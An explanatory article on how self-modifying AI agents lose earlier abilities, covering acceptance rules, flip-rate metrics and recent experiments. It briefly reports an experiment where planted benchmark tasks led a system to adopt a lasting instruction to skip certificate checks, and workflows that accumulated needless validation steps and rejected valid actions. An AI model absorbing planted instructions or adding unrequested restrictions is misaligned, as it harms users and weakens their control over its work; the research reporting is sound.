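# Detecting Lost Capabilities When AI Systems Modify Themselves

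## Self-modification, regressions and the tests that look for them

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own lasting parts, such as its standing instructions, stored memory, program code or neural network weights. Since about 2023, researchers have built many systems that modify themselves repeatedly, usually to score higher on some set of tasks. An edit that helps with some tasks can make the system worse at others, and when each version builds on the last, the damage may persist for many rounds after the edit. Engineers call this damage a regression, which is the full or partial loss of an ability because of a change. Looking for regressions mostly means testing whether the changed system can still do what the old one did, but it can also mean predicting where an edit is likely to do harm before making it.

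### The parts a system can change

Most systems of this kind are agents. An agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model. They call Σ the scaffold, though it is also commonly called the harness. In practice, a system can edit the following parts:

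| Part | What it is | A change the system might make |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with each task | Adding a rule to run the tests before submitting code |
| Skill | A stored, reusable instruction or piece of code that the agent retrieves for certain tasks | Rewriting its routine for filling in web forms |
| Tool | An external program that the model can call | Writing a new file-search command |
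| Memory | Records of earlier work, with rules for storing and retrieving them | Deleting notes that look out of date |
| Harness code | The program that orders the model calls, reads their output and handles errors | Adding a retry after an unreadable answer |
| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network | Training on its own successful attempts |

The rows overlap a little because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a skill can be stored in a prompt, a tool, a memory entry or the weights.

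A change counts as self-modification only if it lasts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent modifies itself if it writes "test first" into its permanent prompt, but not if it uses that reminder for one submission and then drops it. An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in the same survey, shows why permanence matters. By planting tasks in a benchmark, they led a self-modifying system to add a standing instruction to skip the security check on web certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

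Edits to the harness are quick and easy to reverse, while weight updates take more resources and change the model's behaviour globally. Some systems use both. In *SIA* (2026), one component decides whether the next step rewrites the harness or trains the model, and the weights stay fixed during a harness step. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits its own weights overnight. If it submits an edit, it uses the edited weights the next day, and any new edit the following night is measured against those weights.

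### The modification loop

The procedure is much the same whichever part of itself a system modifies. Pu and colleagues divide it into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates the changed version, and adopts the change if that version passes. In their scheme, the evaluation stage includes checks for regressions on other tasks. Real systems differ a good deal in how thoroughly they run these checks.

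*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the loop on program code. A hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. Both agents call a language model whose weights never change. The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its meta agent receives the location of earlier results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

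A round begins with the choice of a parent. The system keeps its versions in an archive and draws from them at random, with odds that favour high scores and few existing offspring. Each version gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score, m the mean score of the three best versions, and n the number of working children it already has. Suppose the three best versions score 0.34, 0.30 and 0.26, so that m is 0.30. A childless version scoring 0.34 then has a weight of about 0.60, and a childless version scoring 0.14 has about 0.17. After four children the better version's weight drops to 0.12, and the weak one becomes the likelier pick.

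The parent's meta agent then edits a copy of the program, and the loop evaluates the result in stages to save money. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, a new version first attempts 10 tasks and goes on to 50 more only if it does well enough; tasks it never reaches count as zero. Any new version that runs enters the archive with its score, and no comparison with the parent is required. Across five runs of 80 rounds, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on a 50-task training set and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. In the main experiments, the system could not edit the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the rule for choosing parents.

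In some runs the meta agents added their own record-keeping, including a log of scores by version and a memory file of notes. One note concerns a task in which the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. Between versions 64 and 66, accuracy fell from 61% to 52%, and the share of papers the agent predicted were accepted rose from 53% to 94%. With a hundred papers, chance could explain the fall in accuracy but not the rise in predicted acceptances. The meta agent attributed the drop in accuracy to an overcorrection in version 65, and in its next edit it rewrote the prompt to reject borderline papers.

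### Terms from software engineering

Programmers met this problem long before anyone built self-modifying agents. A repair to one feature often breaks another, and old faults come back when a later edit undoes an earlier fix. Programmers responded with regression testing, which means keeping the tests a program has passed and running them again after every change. Teams add a test for each bug they find, so these collections tend to grow, and a full run may eventually take too long to repeat for every edit. Engineers then use change-impact analysis to choose which tests to run. In a standard definition from 1996, Bohner and Arnold described it as identifying a change's potential consequences, or estimating what else must change to accomplish it.

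These terms carry over to AI systems with small adjustments. A regression suite is a kept set of tests for behaviour the system has already shown, rerun after each change. Change-impact analysis is predicting, before full testing, which capabilities or tests a change is likely to affect. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies regression suites to skills. It treats every rewrite of a skill as a potential regression and gives each skill its own suite of deterministic checks on saved inputs. The guarantee against regressions covers only the inputs those checks test, and it does not hold when the agent reworks several skills at once.

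In a task-by-task comparison of two versions, a lost task is one that the old version passed and the new one fails, and a gained task is the reverse. Much of the literature calls these negative and positive flips. A lost task is weaker evidence of a regression than a failed test in ordinary software, because language models usually generate text partly at random. An agent may therefore fail a task today that it passed yesterday, even if none of its parts have changed.

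### PowerPlay: no new task at the price of an old one

A regression suite detects lost capabilities, and an acceptance rule determines from the test results whether a changed version replaces the current one. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) probably gives the earliest clear statement of the strictest such rule. It describes a framework for a program that trains itself by inventing its own problems. The program replaces its current solver only when the modified solver can do a new task that the old one could not, and can still do every task learned before.

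1. Start with some solver *s* and an empty list of solved tasks.
2. A search algorithm generates a candidate program and gives it limited time.
3. Within that time the candidate program invents a task *T*, computes a modified solver *q* from *s*, and tries to demonstrate that *s* cannot solve *T* while *q* solves both *T* and everything on the list. The order of these jobs is free.
4. If the demonstration fails, *s* stays in place and the search moves to the next candidate.
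5. If it succeeds, *q* replaces *s*, *T* joins the list, and the search starts again from step 2.

Solving a task here means passing its deterministic check for success within any limits it sets on running time and solver size. A modified solver that still gets the right answer but exceeds the time limit has failed the old task. Solving an old task substantially faster can count as solving a new one. Rerunning an old task would prove little in a changing environment, so Schmidhuber has the solver replay the recorded inputs and requires exactly the same actions as before. A present-day agent that samples its output would often fail that test even if it had lost no capability.

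Enforcing the rule takes a lot of computation. Some of the search time goes to showing that the old solver cannot already do the new task, but Schmidhuber remarks that often much more goes to checking that the new solver has not forgotten any old ones. The simplest method is to retest every old task. Accepting the hundredth task then takes 99 tests, and building the whole list of 100 takes 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950, not counting tests of failed candidates. Schmidhuber suggests searching for a formal proof instead, or recording which components each task uses and retesting only the tasks that an edit affects. Softer variants of the framework permit some forgetting if overall performance improves.

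Schmidhuber notes that the existing source code of OOPS, his earlier program-search system, already contained a framework for retesting solved tasks. In 2011, PowerPlay made this check a condition of every self-modification. The check protects only the tasks on the list. Schmidhuber observes that a solver that has learned a few tasks can usually generalise to many others that nobody has tried. An edit could remove its ability to do any of these without breaking the rule.

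Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried the framework on two small problems. In the first, a neural network sorted points in a square into two classes. The system repeatedly chose a point and gave it a label that differed from the current network's output. It accepted a retrained network only if it classified the new point and all the earlier ones correctly. About half the search time went on simplifying the network. The boundary between the classes was roughly straight at first and grew more crooked as the system added points.

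In the second experiment, a recurrent network, whose output feeds back into it, steered a simulated eye across a photograph of Lugano. The network had 1,120 connections. Each task consisted of an input the system chose and the internal state the network had to finish in, usually after moving the eye. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system learned 67 new action sequences. It solved 340 tasks in total, including those that only compressed or simplified the network. The search altered between one and fifteen weights at a time, but the edits that produced a new skill changed an average of 2.9 weights. Large edits disturb more of the old tasks and take longer to validate, so the check biased the search towards small ones.

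The result shows that a system can keep learning under a strict no-forgetting rule. It provides little evidence about useful work, since the system set all its own tasks. Srivastava and colleagues also report no comparison run without the check, so it is unclear how much forgetting the check prevented.

### Selecting versions by aggregate score

Most current loops drop the condition about old tasks and compare versions by an aggregate score, one number averaged over all tasks of an evaluation. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, who build on Hyperagents, write it as

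y(h) = (1/|T|) Σ s_τ(h),

the mean of version *h*'s scores *s* on every task τ in the set *T*. The mean keeps no trace of which tasks contributed to it. Take a parent that solves 20 of 50 tasks and a child that gains five and loses three. PowerPlay would turn the child away. Hyperagents would record 0.44 against the parent's 0.40 and, other things being equal, draw the child more often. When a run covers several domains, it averages over those as well, so a gain in one can pay for a loss in another.

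The notes on paper review contain a similar real case. Overall accuracy barely changed between version 55 (63%) and version 64 (61%), but the share of rejected papers recognised correctly fell from 88% to 58%, while the share of accepted papers recognised correctly rose from 38% to 64%.

The looser approach can be reasonably defended, because a version that has lost an ability may still lead to a better one, and the archive keeps its ancestors available. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant with no archive, in which each new version automatically replaced the last. Its median test score on paper review stayed at 0.0, against 0.710 for the full system. This is good evidence for keeping many versions, but it does not test PowerPlay's rule, because the variant accepted every change without checking it. Whoever deploys the result also deploys only one version, so an ability that survives only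 in an ancestor is of no use to them unless they know to go back for it.

Regression rates vary widely by task. *SAGE* (2026) compares a simple acceptance rule with a statistical one. The simple rule had regression rates of 42.8% on the OfficeQA benchmark and 36.5% on LiveMath, but only 4.8% on SearchQA and 2.5% on ALFWorld. The statistical rule eliminated regressions on OfficeQA and LiveMath. It also produced the largest gains in final score on those two benchmarks, from 32.93 to 45.12 on OfficeQA and from 34.15 to 48.78 on LiveMath.

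Some recent loops use a rule of intermediate strictness. *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining agents that do office work under company policies, sorts tasks into categories and requires a new version to reach at least (1 − ε) times the baseline's pass rate in each one. If ε is 0.05, for example, a category with a baseline pass rate of 80% may not fall below 76%, however well the others do. If no candidate meets the requirement in every category, the baseline stays. The rule is laxer than PowerPlay's, since a new version can lose one task if it gains another in the same category. It also takes less compute, because each round tests only a sample of the stored regression cases, but the rest go untested until a later round samples them.

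## How a rising average score hides lost abilities

An aggregate score doesn't show which tasks a version solved, so when an edit adds some abilities and destroys others, the score reflects only the net change.

### Gained and lost tasks

Take a benchmark of 200 tasks. The current version of an agent solves 120 and a modified version solves 130, so the score rises from 60% to 65%. Matching the results task by task might give this:

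| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 100 | 20 (lost) | 120 |
| Old version fails | 30 (gained) | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The agent can now do 30 tasks that it used to fail, but it can no longer do 20 of the 120 tasks it used to solve, which is one in six. If G is the number of gained tasks, L the number lost and N the total, then

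change in score = (G − L) / N = (30 − 20) / 200 = 5 percentage points.

The two scores determine only the difference G − L. An edit that gained 10 tasks and lost none would produce the same pair of scores as one that gained 80 and lost 70. The edit cannot have lost more than 70 tasks, because the new version fails only 70 and every lost task is among them. A version that scores 95% can have lost at most 10 of the 200 tasks, so a very high score can hide few losses. When a score falls, the size of the drop is the minimum loss. A drop of three points means that the edit lost at least 3% of the tasks, and possibly many more.

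### Negative flip rate and negative flip impact

The standard measures of lost tasks come from research on ordinary model updates, in which engineers replace one trained model with another. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. For the 200-task example,

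NFR = L / N = 20 / 200 = 10%.

This rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, which makes updates with different error rates hard to compare. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore divide by the error rate and call the result negative flip impact (NFI):

NFI = NFR / error rate of the new version = 10% / 35% ≈ 29%.

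Of the new version's 70 failures, 20 (29%) are on tasks that the old version could do. The earlier figure of one in six divides those 20 tasks by the old version's successes, and is probably the one that matters most to somebody who relied on the old version. Anyone comparing published figures has to check the denominator, since 10%, 17% and 29% can all describe the same 20 tasks.

Yan and colleagues also compare the number of losses with the number expected if the two versions' failures were unrelated. The new version fails 35% of the time, so it would be expected to fail 35% of the 120 tasks the old version solved, or 42 tasks. It actually fails 20 of them, which is 48% of the expected number. They call this ratio the relative negative flip rate. It should be well below 100% when one version is a light edit of the other, because the two will tend to fail on the same tasks.

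Losses are common even when the score does not change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements go each way, replacing one copy with the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the score. Replacing a small network, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but it also introduced new errors on 4.9% of the images, which is more than the net reduction in errors.

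Two networks with similar average scores can also differ in how much they have lost. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice without trying to prevent losses, the second network had an error rate of 30.3% and a negative flip rate (the share of images that only the first network classified correctly) of 6.4%. They then trained the second network to imitate the first network's outputs, with extra weight on the images the first had classified correctly. The error rate was almost the same, at 30.5%, but the negative flip rate dropped to 2.4%.

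Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a structured representation. In one update, they replaced the language model inside a parser with a larger one. Accuracy on whole sentences rose from 85.7% to 87.0%, yet a quarter of the new parser's errors were on sentences the old one had parsed correctly.

### How weighting can hide a whole group

An average over tasks is also an average over groups of tasks, weighted by their size. Suppose the 200 tasks fall into three groups:

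| Group | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 120 | 70 | 86 | 22 | 6 |
| Web forms | 65 | 41 | 43 | 8 | 6 |
| Calendar | 15 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The pass rate on calendar tasks has fallen from 60% to 7%, and the agent is no longer useful for that work. But calendar tasks make up only 15 of the 200 tasks, so the 53-point fall lowers the aggregate pass rate by about 4 points (15/200 × 53). Code repair adds 8 points and web forms add 1, so the aggregate still rises by 5 points.

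Some benchmark designers give every group equal weight to prevent this. With equal weights, the score in the example falls from 60.5% to 48.2%, so whether the same edit looks like an improvement or a serious setback depends on the weights the designers chose. But one calendar task now moves the score eight times as much as one code-repair task, so a lucky success in the small group can offset several losses in the large one. No choice of weights solves the problem, and even a separate pass rate for each group shows only the net change. In the example, the agent fills in two more web forms overall than before, but fails on six that it used to fill in.

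### Turnover in sixteen self-modifying agents

The most thorough count of gains and losses in self-modifying agents comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*. They tested four published methods that let an agent rewrite its own harness while the weights of its language model, GPT-5.4, stay fixed:

- **Hyperagents**, the self-editing program described earlier.
- **AHE**, which produces a debugging report on each task and then makes one testable change.
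- **A-Evolve**, which distils the agent's recent behaviour into reusable guidance and accepts a new version only if it scores higher than its parent.
- **GEPA**, which revises the agent after reflecting on selected examples and favours parents that hold the best score on at least one task.

Each method worked on two harnesses. In MiniSWE it could edit the source code, but in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it could change only the outer layer, such as prompts, skills and configuration. The two benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 customer-service tasks at a bank, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. Each method ran once on each of the four combinations of harness and benchmark, which gives 16 final agents to compare with their starting points.

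Wang and colleagues then ran every agent eight times on every task. They report the pass rate, the average success over all runs, and Pass@8, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in eight runs. A task counts as lost here if the starting agent solved it at least once and the final agent never did. Each cell below gives the change in pass rate in percentage points, then the tasks gained and lost.

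| | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the starting agent solved at least once | 53 of 97 | 55 of 97 | 77 of 89 | 80 of 89 |
| AHE | +5.4 (15 gained, 4 lost) | +5.9 (12 gained, 6 lost) | +4.4 (4 gained, 3 lost) | +2.1 (5 gained, 4 lost) |
| Hyperagents | +5.2 (13 gained, 10 lost) | +6.6 (11 gained, 2 lost) | +1.8 (3 gained, 4 lost) | +2.7 (2 gained, 5 lost) |
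| A-Evolve | −1.2 (7 gained, 6 lost) | −2.2 (9 gained, 8 lost) | +2.1 (2 gained, 2 lost) | −2.0 (1 gained, 3 lost) |
| GEPA | +0.8 (10 gained, 6 lost) | −0.8 (6 gained, 9 lost) | +2.7 (4 gained, 2 lost) | −1.8 (2 gained, 5 lost) |

All sixteen agents gained some tasks and lost others. On the banking tasks with MiniSWE, AHE raised the pass rate by 5.4 points and Hyperagents by 5.2, so the two look about equal by score. But AHE lost 4 of the 53 tasks that the starting agent could solve, while Hyperagents lost 10. AHE has a negative flip rate of 4% and a negative flip impact of 12%, compared with 10% and 24% for Hyperagents.

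Pass@8 distinguishes these two agents, rising 11.3 points for AHE and 3.1 for Hyperagents, but it also lets gains offset losses. A-Evolve with MiniSWE had a Pass@8 of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2 both before and after, even though the final agent had lost the ability to solve two tasks and gained the ability to solve two others. Pass rate and Pass@8 can also move in opposite directions. Hyperagents with Codex raised the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 by 2.7 points while Pass@8 fell by 3.4, so the final agent succeeded more consistently on fewer tasks.

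Counting only tasks that drop to zero successes misses partial losses. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent must read the text that a set of machine-tool instructions would trace out. The starting Codex agent succeeded in all eight runs. The version modified by Hyperagents succeeded in four and the version modified by A-Evolve in five, because the new versions confused the letter "o" with a zero or the digit 1 with the letter "i". Neither agent has lost the task by the definition above, though someone who relied on them for it would say they had.

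Wang and colleagues examined the records of 22 such cases, chosen because they had the largest changes in the number of successes. In many of them, the agent still had the relevant knowledge but failed on some detail of carrying out the task. In one case, a bank customer wanted a checking account and a savings account. The starting agent completed the request in five of eight runs, but the version modified by AHE stopped after opening the checking account and never succeeded. In another case, two modified agents filed a customer's disputes correctly but entered the wrong date for when the customer noticed the problem. Successes fell from seven to three for one agent and to one for the other. Because the cases were selected for their large changes, they do not show how often each fault occurs.

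The same data contain a real example of weighting. Hyperagents modified Codex using 50 training tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and the researchers set aside 19 more for validation and 20 for a final test. The overall pass rate rose by 2.7 points. The training tasks contributed +3.7 points, the test tasks +0.7, and the validation tasks −1.7. Because the validation tasks make up about a fifth of the benchmark, their contribution of −1.7 points corresponds to a fall of about 8 points within that group.

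Losses also appeared on tasks that had played no part in the modification. Wang and colleagues took the agents modified on banking tasks and ran them on τ²-bench, a set of 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. All four MiniSWE agents had a higher pass rate there than their starting agent, but Pass@8 fell for three of them. Each fall was smaller than one point, so each is weak evidence on its own. Pass@8 also fell for all four Codex agents, by up to one point. On DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks, Pass@8 instead rose for seven of the eight agents modified on Terminal-Bench 2, while the pass rate fell for all four that used MiniSWE.

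The sixteen agents are good evidence that gains and losses usually come together. They don't reliably show which method loses least, because each method ran only once per setting and some of the turnover must be due to chance. In the pair with nearly equal scores, both agents' pass rates rose by about five points, but one agent lost four tasks and the other lost ten.

### Losses that come and go during a run

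Comparing the first and last versions also leaves out everything in between. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that saves versions of an agent as it modifies itself and reruns old tasks on them. In the main experiment, AHE modified an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent went through 80 training tasks five times, with one update after every 20 tasks. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions.

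The starting agent solved 34 of the 80 tasks and the final agent solved 43. The agent gained 13 tasks and lost 4, or 12% of those it could solve at the start. But after the fourth pass through the tasks, it solved only 6 of the 80, so it had lost at least 28 of its original 34. A fault in the part of the harness that assembles messages for the model had made many tasks end in errors regardless of their content. The fifth pass repaired the fault, and most of the abilities came back.

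An agent can lose the ability to solve tasks without losing the knowledge they require. In this episode, the model's weights never changed, but a single broken component blocked access to most of its knowledge. Such a loss is severe but easy to notice and often easy to reverse. The four tasks still lost at the end are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier updates had added stricter answer checks and other constraints, which helped with some tasks but broke others the agent had once solved.

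Even a measure designed to detect forgetting can hide it. Zheng and colleagues define a forgetting score as

max(0, P_start − P_end),

where P is the average performance on the replayed tasks. Applied to the success rates on these 80 tasks, it gives max(0, 42.5% − 53.8%) = 0, even though the agent forgot four tasks. The formula nets gains against losses just as the aggregate score does. If the replay set contained only the 34 tasks that the starting agent solved, the agent could not gain any, and the same formula would give 12%. Zheng and colleagues avoid the trap in their analysis by also reporting gained and lost tasks separately.

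In other runs, the damage was large enough to show in the average. When the agent updated itself after every 10 tasks instead of every 20, its success rate on 35 validation tasks fell from 37% to 23%. With one update per 80 tasks, it fell from 43% to 26%. A run trained only on Humanity's Last Exam improved for three passes and then collapsed, and the final version solved none of the validation or test tasks. An average score works well for detecting failures this broad, but it is least useful when an edit helps with many tasks and breaks a few.

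Zheng and colleagues also compared AHE with TF-GRPO, a method that learns from groups of attempts. With either method, the agent solved six more of the 35 validation tasks. On 80 computing and engineering questions from outside the training subjects, the agent modified by AHE went from 18 to 23 correct, while the one modified by TF-GRPO went from 21 to 19. A net loss of two questions is weak evidence of a lost ability. A clearer loss occurred when AHE modified an agent that ran on GPT-5.4. Its score rose 5.5 points on test tasks from the training subjects but fell 7.5 points on the outside questions, a net loss of six out of 80.

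### Losses after changes to workflows, skills, weights and memory

In all these experiments, the agents changed their harness. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for losses after changes to an agent's workflow (the sequence of steps and prompts it follows), skill library, weights and memory. In each case, the agent first adapted to one set of tasks, then kept modifying itself for another. The researchers compared an ordinary self-modification method with a variant designed to protect old abilities, testing both on the old tasks.

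They conclude that all four kinds of change erode earlier abilities. However, their main results for workflows, skills and weights compare the two methods with each other after the modification, and measuring how much an agent has forgotten requires its score before the change. After workflow changes, the ordinary method scored 41.8% on the old tasks and the safeguarded one 52.8%. If the original workflow had scored 45%, the ordinary method would have lost about three points and the safeguarded one would have gained about eight. If it had scored 60%, the ordinary method would have lost about 18 points and the safeguarded one about seven.

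In the memory experiment, the agent kept notes on useful strategies for solving maths problems, while its model stayed the same. Yu and colleagues tested two models on three branches of mathematics. After the agent had built up notes on the old problems, it answered 83.9% of them correctly on average. It then updated its notes while working on new problems, and its accuracy on the old ones fell to 81.6%. With the safeguard, which protects notes that have repeatedly proved useful, accuracy fell only to 83.3%. The drop of 2.3 points without the safeguard is modest, but it is a net figure. The agent must have stopped solving at least 2.3% of the old problems, and more if it also began solving some that it had previously got wrong.

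For workflows, the evidence of harm is fairly strong even without a starting score. The agent began with a workflow built for simple customer-service tasks and repeatedly rewrote it to handle complex ones. Ordinary rewriting kept adding validation steps, and the final workflow rejected valid but slightly unusual actions and sometimes gave up on conversations it could have rescued. With GPT-5.1, it scored lower than the safeguarded workflow on simple tasks and also on the complex tasks that the rewriting was meant to improve (23.9% against 33.4%). Ordinary rewriting therefore seems to have produced a workflow that was worse on both kinds of task, rather than trading old abilities for new ones.

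These figures come from small samples. Of the 68 simple tasks, the ordinary workflow solved 27 and the safeguarded one solved 35. The reported averages give equal weight to retail, telecoms and air travel, although air travel had only 14 simple tasks. The gap there, 57.1% against 64.3%, is a difference of one task.

In the skills experiment, the agent studied algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Its skill library had limited space, so new skills replaced the ones the agent used least. Yu and colleagues found that the agent got worse at algebra as it moved on to the later subjects. At the end, using GPT-4o mini, it scored 82.6% in algebra with the ordinary method and 84.4% with the safeguarded one. The gap was widest in number theory, at 73.5% against 76.1%. But the agent studied number theory last and had no chance to forget it, so that gap reflects how well it learned new material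 with each method.

The weights experiment followed the same pattern with medical exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Accuracy in anatomy again declined as the models trained on the later subjects, and the safeguard helped by about one point. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, finished at 29.4% in anatomy with the ordinary method and 30.5% with the safeguard. Random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so this model had little ability left to measure. The larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, gives a more informative comparison, with 68.9% for the ordinary method and 70.3% with the safeguard. Yu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the damage depends on the direction of an update as well as its size.

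### Agents that lost little or nothing

Agents that modify themselves do not always lose old abilities. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long streams of office, programming and research tasks in which later tasks can depend on facts or files from earlier ones. Each agent ran in three conditions. In the reset condition, it started every task afresh. In the frozen condition, it kept its files and other saved state from task to task but could not update itself. In the evolving condition, it kept its saved state and could also update itself. One type of stream mainly tested knowledge, and the other tested practical capabilities.

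With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, an agent called Hermes, which updates its own memory and skills, did better in the evolving condition than in the frozen one. Its mean score out of 100 rose from 68.4 to 74.8 on knowledge and from 51.1 to 65.0 on capabilities. Prime Agent, which refines its own harness, scored lower on knowledge when evolving (64.1) than when frozen (70.8), and it scored 61.7 in the reset condition. Someone who compared the evolving agent only with the reset one would therefore record a gain of 2.4 points and miss that the agent did better still with its updates switched off.

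Chen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and the software changed between some of them, so they caution that these differences do not establish what the updates caused. The scores are also averages, so Hermes may have lost any number of tasks below the ceiling despite its improvement.

After studying the sixteen agents, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by building a fifth method, which breaks ties between equally good parents in favour of the one with fewer regressions. In each of the four settings, it raised the pass rate more than any of the original methods did, by 3.5 to 7.9 points. It still lost one to five tasks, but large gains evidently do not require large losses.

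The closest case to improvement without loss comes from metasurface design. A metasurface is a thin layer patterned with tiny structures that control how it reflects or transmits light. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic Framework for Metasurface Inverse Design*, built an agent that writes programs to design these surfaces, and a physics simulator checks each design against the task's requirements. A second agent studies the failures and rewrites the first agent's skill file, a plain-text guide to the work. The model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the simulator stay fixed. A new skill file replaces the current best only if it ranks strictly higher on 15 validation tasks.

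Huang and colleagues compared the original skill file with the final one on three sets of 50 test tasks. One set contained the same types of design as the training tasks, and the other two contained types absent from training. In set B, but not in set A, the validation tasks came from the same class of device as the test tasks.

| Test set | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
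| Same types | 19 | 37 | 18 | 0 |
| New types, set A | 46 | 45 | 1 | 2 |
| New types, set B | 10 | 45 | 35 | 0 |

The two sets without losses had only 29 solved tasks between them at the start, so there was not much to lose. The result is still some evidence that the edits did less harm here than in the 200-task example, where the agent lost one in six of its old successes. At that rate, it would have lost about five of the 29.

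Several features of the system probably helped. The original skill file was a minimal guide to setting up the simulator, so the edits mostly added instructions and could damage few good ones. The agent also gets several attempts at each task, with feedback from the simulator in between, so it can still succeed when an edit makes its first attempt worse. There is little sign that these retries hid a decline, since the average number of attempts fell from 4.1 to 2.3 on the familiar types and from 4.4 to 1.8 on set B.

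On set A, the agent already solved 46 of the 50 tasks, so it had far more solved tasks that it could lose. It lost two and gained one, which lowered its score by one task, from 92% to 90%. Both lost designs still ran correctly in the simulator but fell short of a target, and Huang and colleagues describe them as near misses.

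## Choosing which capabilities to track and how to score them

An aggregate score can hide losses, so an engineer has to break it into parts to notice them. These parts are usually capabilities, which are groups of tasks that rely on the same ability and share a score. How the tasks are grouped affects which losses are visible.

### Tasks, groups and behaviours

The smallest part is a single task. Gains on other tasks can't offset a loss on it, but its result is unreliable. In *VISE*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) evaluated a skill-revision method called Self-Refine twice on the same benchmark. The agent fully solved 50 tasks each time, but nine of the tasks it solved in the first evaluation were not among the 50 it solved in the second. Someone comparing the two lists would think that the agent had lost almost a fifth of its successes. Scoring tasks in groups evens out some of this variation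 but lets gains offset losses within each group.

An engineer can also track a behaviour that is visible in the record of a run, such as whether the agent makes a backup before repairing a file. The same behaviour can occur in many tasks, and it can explain why a score changed. Wang and colleagues examined the run records of 22 cases, in which success increased in 13 and decreased in nine. In seven of the increases, the main difference was that the modified agent preserved its inputs or did things in a workable order. On one database-recovery task, the starting agent destroyed the log it needed while inspecting it and failed all eight runs. The modified agent copied the log first and succeeded in seven. Four of the nine decreases came from getting an exact detail wrong.

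A good behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result, however. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied self-modifying systems that play Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. The early version of one system, Voyager, which writes its own skills, never built an open four, a row of four stones with both ends free. The final version built one in all 20 test games and could have won on its next move. Each time, its control script blocked the opponent's threat instead, and Voyager lost all 20 games.

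Another system in the study, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), rewrites its strategy code. Its original version chose an acceptable move in 48.7% of 1,756 fixed board positions, and its final version did so in 63.0%. But the original won all 20 games against a programmed opponent, and the final version won none. The percentage of acceptable moves counts every position equally, while a few bad moves can decide a game. At least one score should therefore measure the outcome users care about.

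### Ways of forming groups

| Grouping | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Repository, subject or difficulty | Abilities that cut across labels |
| Required tools or skills | All tasks that need the calendar tool | Losses in planning or judgement that do not depend on one tool |
| Clusters of similar runs | Runs that search, edit a file and then test it | Rare abilities inside a large cluster |
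| Behavioural checklist | Whether the answer stays the same when a name changes | Any behaviour that nobody thought to list |

Task labels take the least work to use, because most benchmarks already have them. Grouping by tools or clusters takes more care. If an edit leads the agent to use a different tool, a task may move to another group, and the two versions' scores for a group will no longer cover the same tasks. It is safer to assign each task to a group once, based on what the task requires or how the baseline version approached it, and keep that assignment for later versions.

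The same tasks can also be grouped in several ways. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve by studying their own past runs. It sorts 40 office tasks into nine families, including one in which the agent must write a draft without publishing it. It also classifies the tasks by what the automatic checks demand, and eight require strictly structured output. An edit that damaged only the agent's ability to produce structured output would show most clearly in the second grouping.

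Checklists start from behaviours instead of existing tasks. The best-known example is CheckList, a method for testing language software that *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced. It lays out a grid with a capability in each row and a type of test in each column:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- **Invariance tests** change something that should not matter and expect the same output. Replacing one city with another in a review, for instance, should not change whether the software classes it as positive.
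- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding a complaint to a review should not make its rating more positive.

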